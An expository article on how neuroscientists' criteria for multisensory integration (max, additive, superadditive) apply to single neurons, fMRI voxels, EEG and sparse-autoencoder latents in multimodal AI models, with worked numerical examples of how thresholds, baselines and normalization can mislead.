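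Colonius and Diederich analyzed the responses of a neuron in a cat's superior colliculus to 20 presentations of each kind. The responses averaged 8.05 impulses for V, 5.75 for A and 19.15 for VA. Sorting and pairing gave M = 8.85, which lowered the index from 138 to 116 percent. They say that such a drop could mean the neuron no longer qualifies as "multisensory", depending on the criterion. That seems unlikely for this neuron, since its combined response is more than twice the stricter benchmark, M, and well above the sum of V and A.

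The new index was significantly lower than the old one in 23 of the 27 blocks in which both senses evoked a response. Some drop is expected, because M can never be smaller than the larger average and is bigger whenever the ranges of the two responses overlap enough. How many of the 27 would stop counting as multisensory depends instead on a statistical test of VA against M.

The neurons most at risk respond about equally to sight and sound alone, and modestly more to the two together. If V and A are Poisson-distributed and both average 26, and VA averages 30, the old index is 15 percent and the new one is −0.2 percent. If A averages 5 instead, the new index is also 15 percent, because the sound almost never produces the larger response.

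Colonius and Diederich assume that a neuron responds strongly to one input when it responds weakly to the other because this is the most conservative assumption. They don't claim that neurons really behave this way, though it could happen if a neuron had a limited capacity to process both inputs at once. So a neuron that does integrate can fail the test, and failing shows only that probability summation could explain the response. The benchmark also assumes that the light evokes the same range of responses with or without the sound.

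Looking at every response, not just the average, can settle some of these cases. Colonius and Diederich (2025), in *Measuring Multisensory Integration in Reaction Time*, propose relative entropy, which measures how far an observed distribution p is from a predicted distribution q:

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

In the example with 2 or 6 impulses, the most conservative version of following the stronger input predicts exactly 6 impulses on every combined presentation. If the neuron does this, D is 0. If it fires 4 half the time and 8 the other half, the average is still 6 and both indexes stay the same, but D is infinite because the prediction gives 4 and 8 zero probability. A single response of 8 is enough to show that the neuron isn't just passing on a 2 or a 6.

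The score depends heavily on the choice of prediction. Colonius and Diederich also define a version that compares the combined responses directly with each set of unimodal ones. In that version, the neuron that always fires 6 scores log 2, or about 0.69, and looks as if it integrates. They developed the measure for reaction times, illustrated it only with theoretical examples, and suggest extending it to impulse counts.

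### Inverse effectiveness

A neuron's enhancement index also depends on how strong the stimuli are. Weak stimuli tend to produce the largest proportional gains, which is called inverse effectiveness. One common explanation is that a faint rustle adds a lot to a glimpse of movement but very little to a clear view. Stevenson and colleagues advise using weak stimuli that are close together in space and time to find enhancement, and doing the reverse to find depression. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret if the stimuli were strong. Merrikhi and colleagues raise inverse effectiveness as a possible factor in why most of their auditory-cortex neurons that responded to several senses showed no integration.

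Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2011), in *A normalization model of multisensory integration*, explain the pattern by divisive normalization, in which the activity of the whole population divides each neuron's response. Each neuron first takes a weighted sum of its two inputs:

E = d₁I₁ + d₂I₂

It then responds with

R = Eⁿ / (aⁿ + average of Eⁿ over the population)

The weights d₁ and d₂ are fixed for each neuron, n makes the response accelerate, and a sets how strong an input must be to have much effect. Suppose an invented population of identical neurons has both weights equal to 1, n = 2 and a = 3, with R multiplied by 100 for convenience. With one input of strength 3, E² is 9 and the response is 100 × 9/(9 + 9) = 50. With both inputs at that strength, E² is 36 and the response is 100 × 36/(9 + 36) = 80.

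| Strength of each input | One input | Both inputs | Against the larger | Against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30.8 | +208% | +54% |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | +60% | −20% |
| 9 | 90 | 97.3 | +8% | −46% |

A single rule thus makes the same neuron superadditive for weak inputs and subadditive for strong ones. The superadditivity comes from the exponent n. If n is 1, the response never exceeds the sum, but the proportional gain still shrinks as the inputs get stronger. Inverse effectiveness therefore doesn't require superadditivity.

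Normalization also makes a more unusual prediction. Suppose that most of the population still weights both inputs equally, but a few neurons give less weight to the second. At an input strength of 3, the model gives:

| Weight on input 2 | Input 1 alone | Input 2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 45 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

In the middle row, the second input excites the neuron when presented alone but reduces its response to the first, because it adds a little to the neuron's own sum and a lot to the divisor. Ohshiro and colleagues regard this effect as a signature of normalization, because the alternative models they tried without normalization did not produce it. The neuron in the bottom row receives no direct input from the second sense, but stimulating that sense more than halves its response. By the max criterion, the neuron shows significant depression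 and counts as multisensory, although the interaction happens in the population around it.

Inverse effectiveness alone is much weaker evidence for normalization, since simpler mechanisms also produce it. Ghosh and Butler note that ordinary model neurons with a threshold or an S-shaped response can show it, as well as responses ranging from subadditive to superadditive. *Audiovisual integration in the Mauthner cell enhances escape probability and reduces response* studies the goldfish Mauthner cell, which triggers escape. A model neuron that only summed incoming currents and fired at a threshold reproduced the fish's improved responses to combined stimuli. If the threshold is 10, two inputs of 6 will fire the cell only together, while two inputs of 12 will each fire it alone, so combining them improves nothing.

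A neuron that only follows the stronger input can also show inverse effectiveness. With Poisson-distributed responses and under the most conservative assumption, its enhancement index would be about 39 percent if V and A both averaged 4 impulses, and 8 percent if both averaged 100. Random variation is proportionally larger for small counts, so taking the larger of the two responses raises the average by a larger percentage.

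The pattern can also come from the analysis. Holmes (2009), in *The principle of inverse effectiveness in multisensory integration*, argued that researchers will often find it if they sort their data afterwards by the size of the unimodal responses. The cause is regression towards the mean. In a hypothetical set of neurons, each has a true mean response of 10 impulses to a light, fewer to a sound and 12 to both, an enhancement of 20 percent. With few presentations, the measured response to the light will by chance be 8 for some neurons, 10 for others and 12 for the rest. Chance affects the response to both stimuli separately, so that response still averages 12 in each group.

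| Measured V | Average measured VA | Apparent enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | +50% |
| 10 | 12 | +20% |
| 12 | 12 | 0% |

This looks like inverse effectiveness even though the neurons are identical. Holmes's solution is to choose several levels of stimulus strength before the experiment and compare them. Another solution would be to sort the neurons by their responses to half of the presentations and calculate the enhancement from the other half.

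*Multisensory integration enhances audiovisual responses in the Mauthner cell*, a second goldfish study, reports that stronger unimodal responses went with smaller gains across 174 measurements, whether the researchers compared the combined response with the larger unimodal response or with the sum of the two. The average combined responses were additive or subadditive, so inverse effectiveness again occurred without superadditivity. The researchers varied the stimulation by design, but they pooled all the conditions and related the gain to the measured unimodal responses, so regression towards the mean may explain part of the relationship.

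### Testing many combinations in one model

Fixing many stimulus levels in advance makes integration harder to detect when each combination is tested separately. In *Nonlinear visuoauditory integration in the mouse superior colliculus*, researchers showed awake mice dark spots at four contrasts and played noise at four intensities, each from three directions, and repeated each of the 144 combinations 30 times. Testing every combination separately creates 144 chances of a false positive per neuron, so each test has to be very strict, and only 4 neurons passed.

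They therefore fitted one model to all the responses. In simplified form, it is

R = α^δ × (V + A + b)

where b is the spontaneous firing rate, V and A are smooth functions of the strength of each stimulus, and δ depends on the direction and intensity of the sound. All the neurons recorded in one mouse share the same δ, while each neuron has its own α, which sets how strongly δ affects it. If α^δ is 1, the neuron simply adds. With α = 2, the multiplier is 1.4 when δ is 0.5 and 0.5 when δ is −1. If V is 4, A is 3 and b is 0, the response is then 9.9 or 3.5 instead of 7.

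Of the 403 neurons in the model, 190 had a significant α. At the most favourable stimulus, 70 of these were significantly superadditive and 53 significantly subadditive, while the other 67 didn't differ significantly from addition. Letting the multiplier depend on the sound removed about three quarters of the misfit left by a purely additive model, whereas letting it depend on the light removed less than a tenth. The researchers developed the analysis on four mice and confirmed the results on four others.

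In the fitted model, responses to combined input exceeded the sum of the responses to its parts only when the sound was weak and came from close to the part of space the neuron responds to. One example neuron was superadditive for sounds of 20 and 30 decibels and subadditive at 40 and 50. Someone who tested it at a single intensity would have seen only one of these behaviors and classified it accordingly. The researchers chose the intensities beforehand, so sorting by measured responses can't explain the change with intensity.

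The figure of 190 needs more caution. Only 65 of the 403 neurons responded to both light and sound in the period the researchers modelled, so at least 125 of the 190 responded to just one. For a neuron that responds only to sound, V is zero and the formula becomes α^δ × (A + b), which depends only on the sound. Some neurons fire less for loud sounds than for quiet ones, and the smooth function A can't describe that, so α may capture it instead. A significant α in such a neuron could therefore reflect an unusual response to sound, with no contribution from vision. In neurons that respond to both, a significant α is better evidence of an interaction, because the fit implies that the sound changes how much the light adds.

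## When one measurement mixes several sources: the brain-imaging dispute

The max and additive criteria come from work on single neurons, but a brain scanner can't isolate a single neuron. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks (voxels) and tracks blood flow and oxygen in each as an indirect sign of neural activity. In their 2014 review, Stevenson and colleagues note that even with the most powerful scanners used in human research, each voxel contains tens to hundreds of thousands of neurons. A voxel's signal combines all their responses, and researchers have disagreed since about 2000 about what such a mixed signal can show. The same problem arises for any unit in an AI model that responds to more than one feature.

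### A voxel that passes without one multisensory neuron

Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond only to light and the other half only to sound. Each neuron fires 10 impulses for its own stimulus and none for the other, and the voxel's signal is the average number of impulses per neuron. Light alone gives V = 5, because half the neurons stay silent, and sound alone gives A = 5. Light and sound together activate every neuron, so VA = 10.

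This voxel easily passes the max criterion, with an enhancement index of 100 percent, although it contains no multisensory neurons. Researchers call this areal convergence because the two senses reach the same area, as opposed to neuronal convergence, in which they reach the same neurons.

Calvert, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Detection of Audio-Visual Integration Sites in Humans by Application of Electrophysiological Criteria*, turned to a stricter test from single-cell recordings, where a combined response can exceed the sum of its parts. A little algebra shows why superadditivity helps. If the signal is an average over several types of neuron, and pₖ is the share of type k, then

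VA − (V + A) = Σₖ pₖ (VAₖ − Vₖ − Aₖ)

The bracket is zero for neurons that respond to one sense and ignore the other, so no mixture of them can exceed the sum, whatever the proportions. This argument requires the signals from different neurons to add together in the scanner, which Stevenson and colleagues say is roughly true as long as the signal is not near its minimum or maximum.

### Known multisensory areas that fail the test

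The superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, should be easy to identify as multisensory, because recordings in monkeys have found multisensory neurons there. In three fMRI experiments, Beauchamp and colleagues (2004) found that the area around its rear responded to both sights and sounds, and more to objects than to complex but meaningless stimuli. When Beauchamp compared the criteria directly in 2005, the max and mean criteria identified the superior temporal sulcus, but superadditivity did not. According to Stevenson and colleagues, most later studies have found the same.

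They give two reasons. Multisensory neurons sit among large numbers of neurons that respond to one sense, and they don't all behave alike. Some are enhanced by a combination, some are depressed and some show no interaction. An invented voxel shows the effect:

| Type of neuron | Share | V | A | VA | VA minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Auditory only | 40% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
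| Superadditive | 5% | 4 | 4 | 14 | +6 |
| Enhanced but subadditive | 10% | 6 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Follows the stronger input | 5% | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Whole voxel | 100% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9.9 | −0.3 |

A fifth of these neurons respond to both senses, and a quarter of those are strongly superadditive, but the voxel as a whole is slightly subadditive. Its enhancement index is 94 percent, lower than the 100 percent of the voxel with no multisensory neurons. The size of the index therefore does not indicate how many neurons integrate.

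Driver and Noesselt (2008), in *Multisensory Interplay Reveals Crossmodal Influences on 'Sensory-Specific' Brain Regions*, report that many researchers responded by adopting the max or mean criterion, partly because recordings had shown that multisensory neurons often just add their inputs. These criteria avoid missing real sites, but they don't protect against mixtures as Calvert and colleagues wanted. If both senses activate a voxel, a response greater than the sum is still good evidence of integration, but a response that doesn't exceed the sum is inconclusive. Weak stimuli make the sum test more sensitive, as inverse effectiveness would predict.

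### Three criteria on one set of scans

Love, Pollick and Latinus (2011), in *Cerebral correlates and statistical criteria of cross-modal face and voice integration*, applied all three criteria to the same 20 people. The participants saw a speaker's face, heard the voice, or got both, as the speaker said "tomorrow" in English or Italian. They pressed a button to indicate the speaker's native language. Each criterion picked out a different set of regions, although visual cortex passed two of the three:

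| Criterion | Regions that passed | Their responses |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Visual cortex on both sides, right motor cortex | The voice alone lowered the signal in visual cortex, and every condition lowered it in motor cortex |
| Max | Left hippocampus, and only at a lenient threshold | The combined response was larger than either single one |
| Mean | Visual cortex, superior temporal cortex, thalamus | The combined response was about the same as the response to the region's preferred sense |

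The responses below baseline explain most of this. For example, a visual region might have V = 8, A = −2 and VA = 8. Adding the voice to the face doesn't change the region's response, but the region still passes the additive criterion, because the sum is only 6, and the mean criterion, because the mean is only 3. It fails the max criterion, which is the correct result in this case.

If a region's signal falls by 3 in every condition, the two single-modality responses sum to −6, and the combined response of −3 exceeds that sum, so the region looks superadditive. The button press might have caused such a fall in the right motor cortex, which controls the left hand, because participants pressed with the right hand in all three conditions but not during rest. Anything common to all the conditions counts twice in the sum and once in the combined response, so a common rise makes a region look subadditive.

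Love and colleagues conclude that superadditivity is a strict test only where each sense alone raises the signal above baseline. They knew of only one published result that met this condition with clear speech, a cluster of eight voxels in the left superior temporal sulcus that Calvert's group reported in 2000. When the lips and the voice didn't match, the response in the same region fell below the sum of its responses to each alone. That contrast is more persuasive evidence of integration than the superadditivity, because separate visual and auditory neurons should respond in the same way whether or not the lips and the voice match. The contrast could still reflect a difference in attention between matched and mismatched speech.

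In the 2011 study, the rear superior temporal cortex responded to the face alone and to the voice alone but failed the max criterion. Love and colleagues suspect that their clear, loud stimuli had already pushed the signal close to its ceiling.

Researchers still use the additive criterion. *Mapping of facial and vocal processing in common marmosets* reports superadditive responses to faces and calls across much of the monkeys' temporal, parietal and frontal cortex, and in visual and auditory cortex. A map of where VA exceeds V + A doesn't show whether V or A was negative, so a result this widespread needs that check.

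### The choice of zero

A neuron that fires no impulses has a natural zero. An fMRI signal has only a difference from some comparison condition, such as looking at a cross on a blank screen. Stevenson, Kim and James (2009), in *An additive-factors design to disambiguate neuronal and areal convergence*, point out that the additive criterion subtracts this baseline twice on one side and once on the other:

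(V − baseline) + (A − baseline) < VA − baseline

With invented raw signals of 104 for the light, 103 for the sound and 106 for both, the verdict depends entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline | V | A | Sum | VA | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Subadditive |
| 101 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Additive |
| 102 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Superadditive |

They found such a reversal in real scans. Eleven people watched and heard single spoken words, which the researchers had degraded to five levels of difficulty. At the level where people were right 75 percent of the time, the response in the superior temporal sulcus was significantly superadditive against a fixation cross and significantly subadditive against visual and acoustic noise. (The paper contradicts itself about whether the response at the 65 percent level also changed.)

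The max criterion avoids this problem because the baseline cancels when two responses are compared. But it can't rule out a mixture of single-sense neurons, which was the original problem.

### Comparing differences instead of sums

The alternative that Stevenson, Kim and James propose is the additive-factors method, which the psychologist Saul Sternberg developed in 1969 for reaction times. The researcher varies something else, such as the quality of the stimuli, and measures how much each response changes. If ΔV is the response to a clear picture minus the response to a degraded one, and ΔA and ΔVA are the same for sound and for both together, the test is whether

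ΔV + ΔA ≠ ΔVA

The baseline cancels within each difference. If degrading the stimuli lowers the mixed voxel's response to each single modality from 5 to 3, and its response to the combination from 10 to 6, the two single-modality drops add up to 4. This equals the combined drop, so the test correctly shows no interaction. If the combined response falls only from 8 to 6, its drop is 2 instead of the 4 predicted from the single modalities, which is a form of inverse effectiveness.

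The superior temporal sulcus showed this interaction in two experiments, one with speech and one with films of tools in use, but nearby regions that responded mainly to vision or mainly to sound did not.

A ceiling on the signal could produce the same result. If the mixed voxel's signal can't go above 9, its combined response falls by only 3, from 9 to 6, instead of the expected 4. The single-sense regions can't rule this out, because their combined response is barely larger than their best single one. But in the superior temporal sulcus, the combined response rose almost linearly across the five levels of quality, which makes a ceiling less likely.

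A third experiment scanned the whole brain and found interactions in many more regions. In some, including the insula and the caudate nucleus, the signal rose as the stimuli got worse. The researchers link these regions to earlier findings about missing or conflicting information. These regions may therefore track how hard the task is, so an interaction there need not mean that signals from sight and sound converge on the same neurons.

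A neuron that adds its two inputs also gives ΔVA = ΔV + ΔA, exactly as two separate populations do. Addition can be the optimal way to combine inputs, as Colonius and Diederich note, so the method can miss a neuron that integrates optimally. It also multiplies the number of conditions, which leaves fewer trials for each.

In an adaptation experiment, the researcher repeats a sound until the neurons that respond to it respond less, then shows the matching picture. In the mixed voxel, the visual neurons have not adapted, so the response stays at 5. If the same neurons respond to both senses, the response drops. *fMR-adaptation indicates selectivity to audiovisual content congruency in distributed clusters* used this method with letters and speech sounds, and found that adaptation in parts of the superior temporal cortex depended on whether the letter and sound matched. The size of the response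 alone might not have revealed this effect.

### Superadditive patterns in EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and each electrode picks up activity from many parts of the brain. Electrical fields add linearly, so two separate populations of neurons should produce the sum of their signals. Buhmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 41 people who judged the position of flashes, clicks and the two together, in *Inverted encoding of neural responses to audiovisual stimuli reveals super-additive multisensory enhancement*. The average response to the combination did not differ from the sum of the responses to flashes and clicks alone.

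They then used the pattern across electrodes to work out whether each stimulus had come from the left or the right. They scored this with d′, the distance between the average left and right responses in units of the noise. For two independent sources of evidence, the best possible combination gives

d′_VA = √(d′_V² + d′_A²)

If d′ were 0.4 for flashes and 0.3 for clicks, the predicted d′ for the combination would be 0.5. From about 160 to 220 milliseconds after the stimulus, the measured d′ for the combination exceeded the prediction. Buhmann and colleagues describe this as superadditive, although in the example here, a value of 0.55 would exceed the prediction but fall below the plain sum of 0.7.

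Separate populations could produce some of this effect. Suppose that at one electrode the flash's position shifts the voltage by 4 units and the click's position shifts it by 3, while the background noise has a standard deviation of 10. The d′ values are then 0.4 for the flash and 0.3 for the click. If the signals add, presenting both shifts the voltage by 7 against the same noise, for a d′ of 0.7. The formula predicts only 0.5 because it is for two recordings with separate noise, whereas a combined presentation gives one recording that contains the noise once.

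The second benchmark, which decoded position from the flash and click recordings placed side by side, has the same weakness. How much this matters depends on how far the two patterns overlap. Position information came mainly from electrodes at the back of the head for flashes and at the sides for clicks, so the overlap may have been small.

Eye movements are another concern, because the effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded trials with even small ones. They argue that eye movements are an unlikely cause, partly because electrodes near the eyes gave much less information about position than those further back.

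### Speech and touch

*Can you feel what I am saying?* (Răutu, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that passes one criterion but not the other. Thirty people listened to a narrator over six background talkers. In some conditions, they also held a tube that vibrated with the rhythm of the narrator's speech. The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, to measure how closely activity in the auditory cortex followed the syllable rhythm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

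In the right auditory cortex, the peak values were 0.028 for speech alone and 0.039 for speech with matching vibrations. Vibrations alone gave 0.027 nearby. The combined value exceeded both, which satisfies the max criterion. Two separate populations of neurons could also produce this result, so Răutu and colleagues tested for superadditivity as well.

The choice of zero matters here too, because even unrelated signals score above zero on this measure. The raw values add up to 0.055, far above 0.039, but that sum includes the chance level twice. After the researchers subtracted an estimate of chance from each value, the combined response was not significantly greater than the sum (t(29) = 0.37, p = .36).

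Either integration or a mixture of touch neurons and hearing neurons could explain this result. Vibrations taken from a different part of the narrator's speech did not produce the gain, which both explanations predict. Neurons driven only by touch would follow whatever rhythm the hand felt, and only matching vibrations have the rhythm of the speech that the researchers were measuring against. The matching vibrations did improve comprehension by 15 percentage points, so the brain must use touch and hearing together somewhere, though not necessarily in the auditory cortex.

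### Mixed units in a model

The voxel's arithmetic also applies to a latent. Suppose an autoencoder with too few latents has merged two unrelated directions into one latent, which has an activation of 5 for photographs of the sky and 5 for text about tax. A photograph of the sky with a question about tax then gives an activation of 10. The latent responds to both modalities and its enhancement index is 100 percent, but it represents two single-modality features that share a unit. A neuron in the model itself can mix features in the same way.

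Recording from single neurons resolves the ambiguity in a voxel because it shows whether both senses reach the same cell. The same check isn't enough for a latent, because both modalities reach the sky-and-tax latent and it remains unclear whether their content is related. A latent that pools evidence for a dog from a blurred photograph and a vague caption could give the same responses of 5, 5 and 10. An additive response therefore supports a claim of integration only if a separate test shows that the image and the text are evidence for the same thing.

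The choice of baseline matters in models too. A neuron might have a value of 2 when the picture and the text are both irrelevant to it. If each relevant input adds 5, the neuron's value is 7 with a relevant picture, 7 with relevant text and 12 with both. The combination looks subadditive because 12 is less than 14. Subtracting the response to a neutral picture with neutral text from all three values gives 5, 5 and 10, which is additive. Comparing clear inputs with degraded ones, as in the additive-factors method, also removes the baseline.

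Researchers can create a mixture themselves by summing a latent's activations over a whole input. In a fused model, a dog latent might be active at 5 on one patch of a photograph and at 5 on the word "dog". The total is 5 for the photograph alone, 5 for the text alone and 10 for both, even though the latent never exceeds 5 at any position and has the same value at the word with or without the photograph. To avoid this, researchers have to compare the latent's value at the same position across conditions.

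## Why these comparisons can mislead on sparse-autoencoder features

Comparing VA with V and A can give the wrong answer because of how the autoencoder computes a latent's value, even when a researcher reads the latent at a single position and it stands for a single concept. Unlike a neuron, which is part of the brain under study and sends impulses to other cells, a latent isn't part of the model under study. In normal use, the model's next layer receives the activation vector x, not the latent's value. So if a step inside the autoencoder creates an interaction, that isn't evidence that the model combines an image with a text.

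No published study appears to have applied the max or additive criterion to sparse-autoencoder latents. The nearest work is probably *Feature Integration Spaces*, in which Claflin argues that networks store "feature identity" and "feature integration" in the same activations and trains autoencoders to capture both, but doesn't use the neuroscientists' criteria. The derivations below are therefore original and untested. They follow from the autoencoder's equations, but their numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how often each failure occurs in real models.

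### A threshold makes addition look like interaction

Suppose that a fused model simply adds what it gets from the image and the text, so that its activation vector at the last word of a question is x = x_image + x_text. If w is the latent's row of encoder weights, the image contributes v = w · x_image and the text contributes t = w · x_text. With ReLU and a bias of −1, the latent's activation is

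z = max(0, v + t − 1)

If v and t are both 1.5, the latent's activation is 0.5 for the image alone, 0.5 for the text alone and 2 for both. The combined response is twice the sum, although the model only added. The autoencoder subtracted 1 from each separate response, and so 2 from their sum, but only 1 from the combined response. Whenever each input activates the latent on its own, the excess is exactly the amount subtracted:

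(v + t − 1) − (v − 1) − (t − 1) = 1

The excess stays at 1 however strong the inputs are, so it shrinks as a percentage as they grow. With contributions of 5 each, the feature's response is 4 to each input alone and 9 to both together, which is 12.5 percent more than the sum of the separate responses. Adding the inputs and then subtracting a constant therefore looks like inverse effectiveness as well as superadditivity.

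A JumpReLU latent instead passes any value above its threshold unchanged. The table compares the ReLU latent with a JumpReLU latent that has a threshold of 1 and no bias.

| Contribution of each input | ReLU: one input, both | Against the sum | JumpReLU: one input, both | Against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0, 0.6 | Sum is zero | 0, 1.6 | Sum is zero |
| 1.5 | 0.5, 2 | +100% | 1.5, 3 | 0% |
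| 3 | 2, 5 | +25% | 3, 6 | 0% |
| 5 | 4, 9 | +12.5% | 5, 10 | 0% |

The JumpReLU latent gives the right answer in the last three rows. In the first row, both latents are inactive for each input alone and active for the two together. A company would look for this pattern in a latent that detects a door photograph together with a question about opening it without a key, but here it arises because neither contribution reaches the threshold alone. The JumpReLU latent also gives the wrong answer if only one contribution is below the threshold. With contributions of 1.5 and 0.8, its responses are 1.5 and 0 to the separate inputs and 2.3 to both together, which is 53 percent above the sum of the separate responses.

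One reason to expect subtraction in ReLU autoencoders is that a latent's pre-activation may be low but still positive when its feature is absent, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out. A ReLU autoencoder can silence these false positives by lowering the bias, but this also lowers every genuine activation. JumpReLU avoids the problem by using a separate threshold.

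Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) looked for such shrinkage in autoencoders trained on OpenAI's language models. They kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then searched for the activations that would reconstruct each input best. These tended to be higher than the encoder's own activations for ReLU autoencoders, but not for TopK autoencoders. This confirms that ReLU activations are too small, but it doesn't show that subtraction is the whole cause. Multiplying every activation by 0.8 would also make them too small, and it would leave all the percentages in the table unchanged.

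Changing the selection step doesn't remove every constant. The TopK encoder that Gao and colleagues use subtracts a learned vector from x before multiplying by the weights, and so does the encoder in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. This shifts each latent's pre-activation by a fixed amount, which can be positive or negative. If the shift is +1 instead of −1, contributions of 1.5 from each modality give responses of 2.5 to each alone and 4 to both together, so the same adding model looks subadditive by 20 percent.

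Ghosh and Butler note that thresholds in model neurons can produce the same effects. But those thresholds are part of the network under study, so a unit that crosses its threshold only when both inputs arrive really does pass on a signal only then.

### Competition between latents

An image and a text together usually involve more concepts than either alone, but TopK still keeps only k latents active. An invented autoencoder with k = 3 receives a photograph of a dog on a beach, the question "How much is a train ticket for a dog?", or both. The pre-activations add exactly:

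| Latent | Photograph alone | Question alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Beach | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Price | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sky | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The dog latent ranks in the top three for the photograph and for the question, so V is 0.4 and A is 0.3. For the combination, its pre-activation rises to 0.7 but it ranks fifth, outside the top three, so VA is 0. Its enhancement index is therefore −100 percent, the strongest depression possible, even though the combined input contains more evidence of a dog than either part.

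Competition can also create false enhancement. With a crowded photograph and a long question, the dog latent might miss the top three when each input is given alone, but reach it when their contributions add, so it would look like a latent that requires both inputs. The error depends on what else is in the picture and the text, so a researcher can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

BatchTopK, which Papadimitriou and colleagues used, relaxes the limit for a single input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that it used one latent for some samples and more than 80 for others on the language model GPT-2 Small. During training, though, it keeps only the largest activations across the whole batch. If someone leaves this rule on during testing, a pair's activations depend on which other pairs are in the batch. A batch of image-text pairs might have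 a higher cutoff than a batch of images alone, which would again look like suppression.

Bussmann and colleagues avoid this by switching to one fixed threshold after training. They find the smallest positive activation in each of several batches and use the average as the cutoff. The autoencoder then works like JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent, which removes the competition but leaves the threshold problem.

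### Scaling every input to the same length

Many researchers rescale activation vectors before encoding them. Gao and colleagues scaled each one to length 1, and Papadimitriou and colleagues used normalized embeddings. Rescaling the vector for a combined input can produce depression even in a model that only adds the two modalities.

If the image contributes the vector (1, 0) and the text contributes (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), which has length √2. Scaling it to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). A latent whose response equals the first number has a V (image alone) of 1, an A (text alone) of 0 and a VA (both together) of 0.71. Adding the text appears to reduce the latent's response by 29 percent, although the image part of the vector was unchanged before scaling.

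The loss depends on the relative lengths of the two parts. If the text part is three times as long as the image part, the image part shrinks to 1/√10, or 0.32, a loss of 68 percent. If the image part is three times as long as the text part, the image part loses only 5 percent. A researcher could easily misread the loss as one modality dominating the other in that latent, when the same division applies to all latents.

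Scaling also hides the addition of the two inputs. If the image and the text both contribute (1, 0), their sum is (2, 0), and scaling returns it to (1, 0). V, A and VA are then all 1, so a latent that receives twice the evidence looks like one that responds only to the stronger input. Combining a dual encoder's image and text embeddings by adding them and rescaling the sum has the same effect.

Dividing every activation vector by the same number doesn't cause this problem. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, divides this way during training, using a fixed number that makes the vectors' average squared length 1. V, A and VA all shrink by the same factor, so any percentage comparing them stays the same.

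The arithmetic resembles divisive normalization in neurons, and part of the effect may also be real in a model. *Gemma Scope* notes that Gemma 2 normalizes vectors at the start and end of each attention and feedforward block. If a text makes the activation vector longer, normalization shrinks the image part that the next block receives. But the shrinking affects every direction equally, so it isn't evidence that a particular latent responds to the relationship between the image and the text.

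### What counts as no image

Alvarado and colleagues measured each neuron's spontaneous firing for one second before the stimuli and subtracted it from the responses. A model has no spontaneous activity to subtract, because it computes nothing between inputs. To measure the response to a question without an image, a researcher has to choose what replaces the image, and each option has a drawback.

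Leaving out the image tokens removes all visual content, but it also changes the sequence. In FuseLIP, which puts 128 image tokens before the text, every word would move 128 places earlier. The comparison would also count effects that any image would have as effects of the particular photograph. One such effect is giving "this" in "How do I open this?" something to refer to.

A blank white image keeps the sequence the same, but the model may represent it as a sheet of paper or a failed download. A grey image has a similar problem, though its pixel values may be closer to those of an average photograph. Random noise doesn't look like any particular object, but it may activate latents for texture or static and is probably unlike most of the model's training images.

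TopK causes a further problem when an image is almost empty. Bussmann and colleagues note that TopK uses the same number of latents however little information the input contains. A blank image can therefore activate latents that stronger ones would exclude on a real photograph.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is exactly the sum of an image contribution and a text contribution. A door photograph contributes 4, the question about the key contributes 2, and a neutral phrase contributes 0, so V is 4 and VA is 6.

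| Stand-in for the image | Its contribution | Question with stand-in (A) | V + A | VA against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image tokens | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0% |
| Blank white image | 1 | 3 | 7 | −14% |
| Grey image | 2 | 4 | 8 | −25% |
| Noise | −1 | 1 | 5 | +20% |

The latent is additive throughout, but it looks additive, subadditive or superadditive depending on the stand-in. Changing the baseline in brain imaging causes the same reversal.

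For an additive latent, the solution is again to measure the response when both inputs are neutral, here the stand-in with the neutral phrase. If R(image, text) is the pre-activation for a pair, the comparison is

I = R(photo, question) − R(photo, neutral) − R(stand-in, question) + R(stand-in, neutral)

With noise as the stand-in, this is 6 − 4 − 1 + (−1) = 0, and the other three stand-ins also give 0. Any fixed contribution from the stand-in cancels because it is added once and subtracted once.

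Even when the latent does respond to an interaction, the size of I still depends on the stand-in. A grey rectangle, for example, might look a little like a closed door. The researcher should therefore report I for more than one stand-in, preferably including a random set of unrelated photographs. Unrelated photographs are normal input for the model, and averaging over many of them reduces the effect of any single photograph's content. This requires running each question through the model many more times.

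### A sample of stimuli instead of trials

To test for superadditivity, Alvarado and colleagues presented each stimulus eight times. They paired every response to the light with every response to the sound and added each pair, which gave 64 possible sums. They drew eight of these sums at random, averaged them, and repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how much the average would vary if the neuron only added the two responses. They counted a combined response as superadditive if it was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the predicted mean.

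This test fails on a latent because a model normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same photograph and question. All 64 sums would be identical, so their standard deviation would be zero. Even a difference of 0.001 from the prediction would then be infinitely many standard deviations.

The variation has to come from different photographs and questions, so that a significant result supports a claim about the kinds sampled. A thousand pictures of the same front door are close to a sample of one, because they can't show whether the latent responds the same way to other doors.

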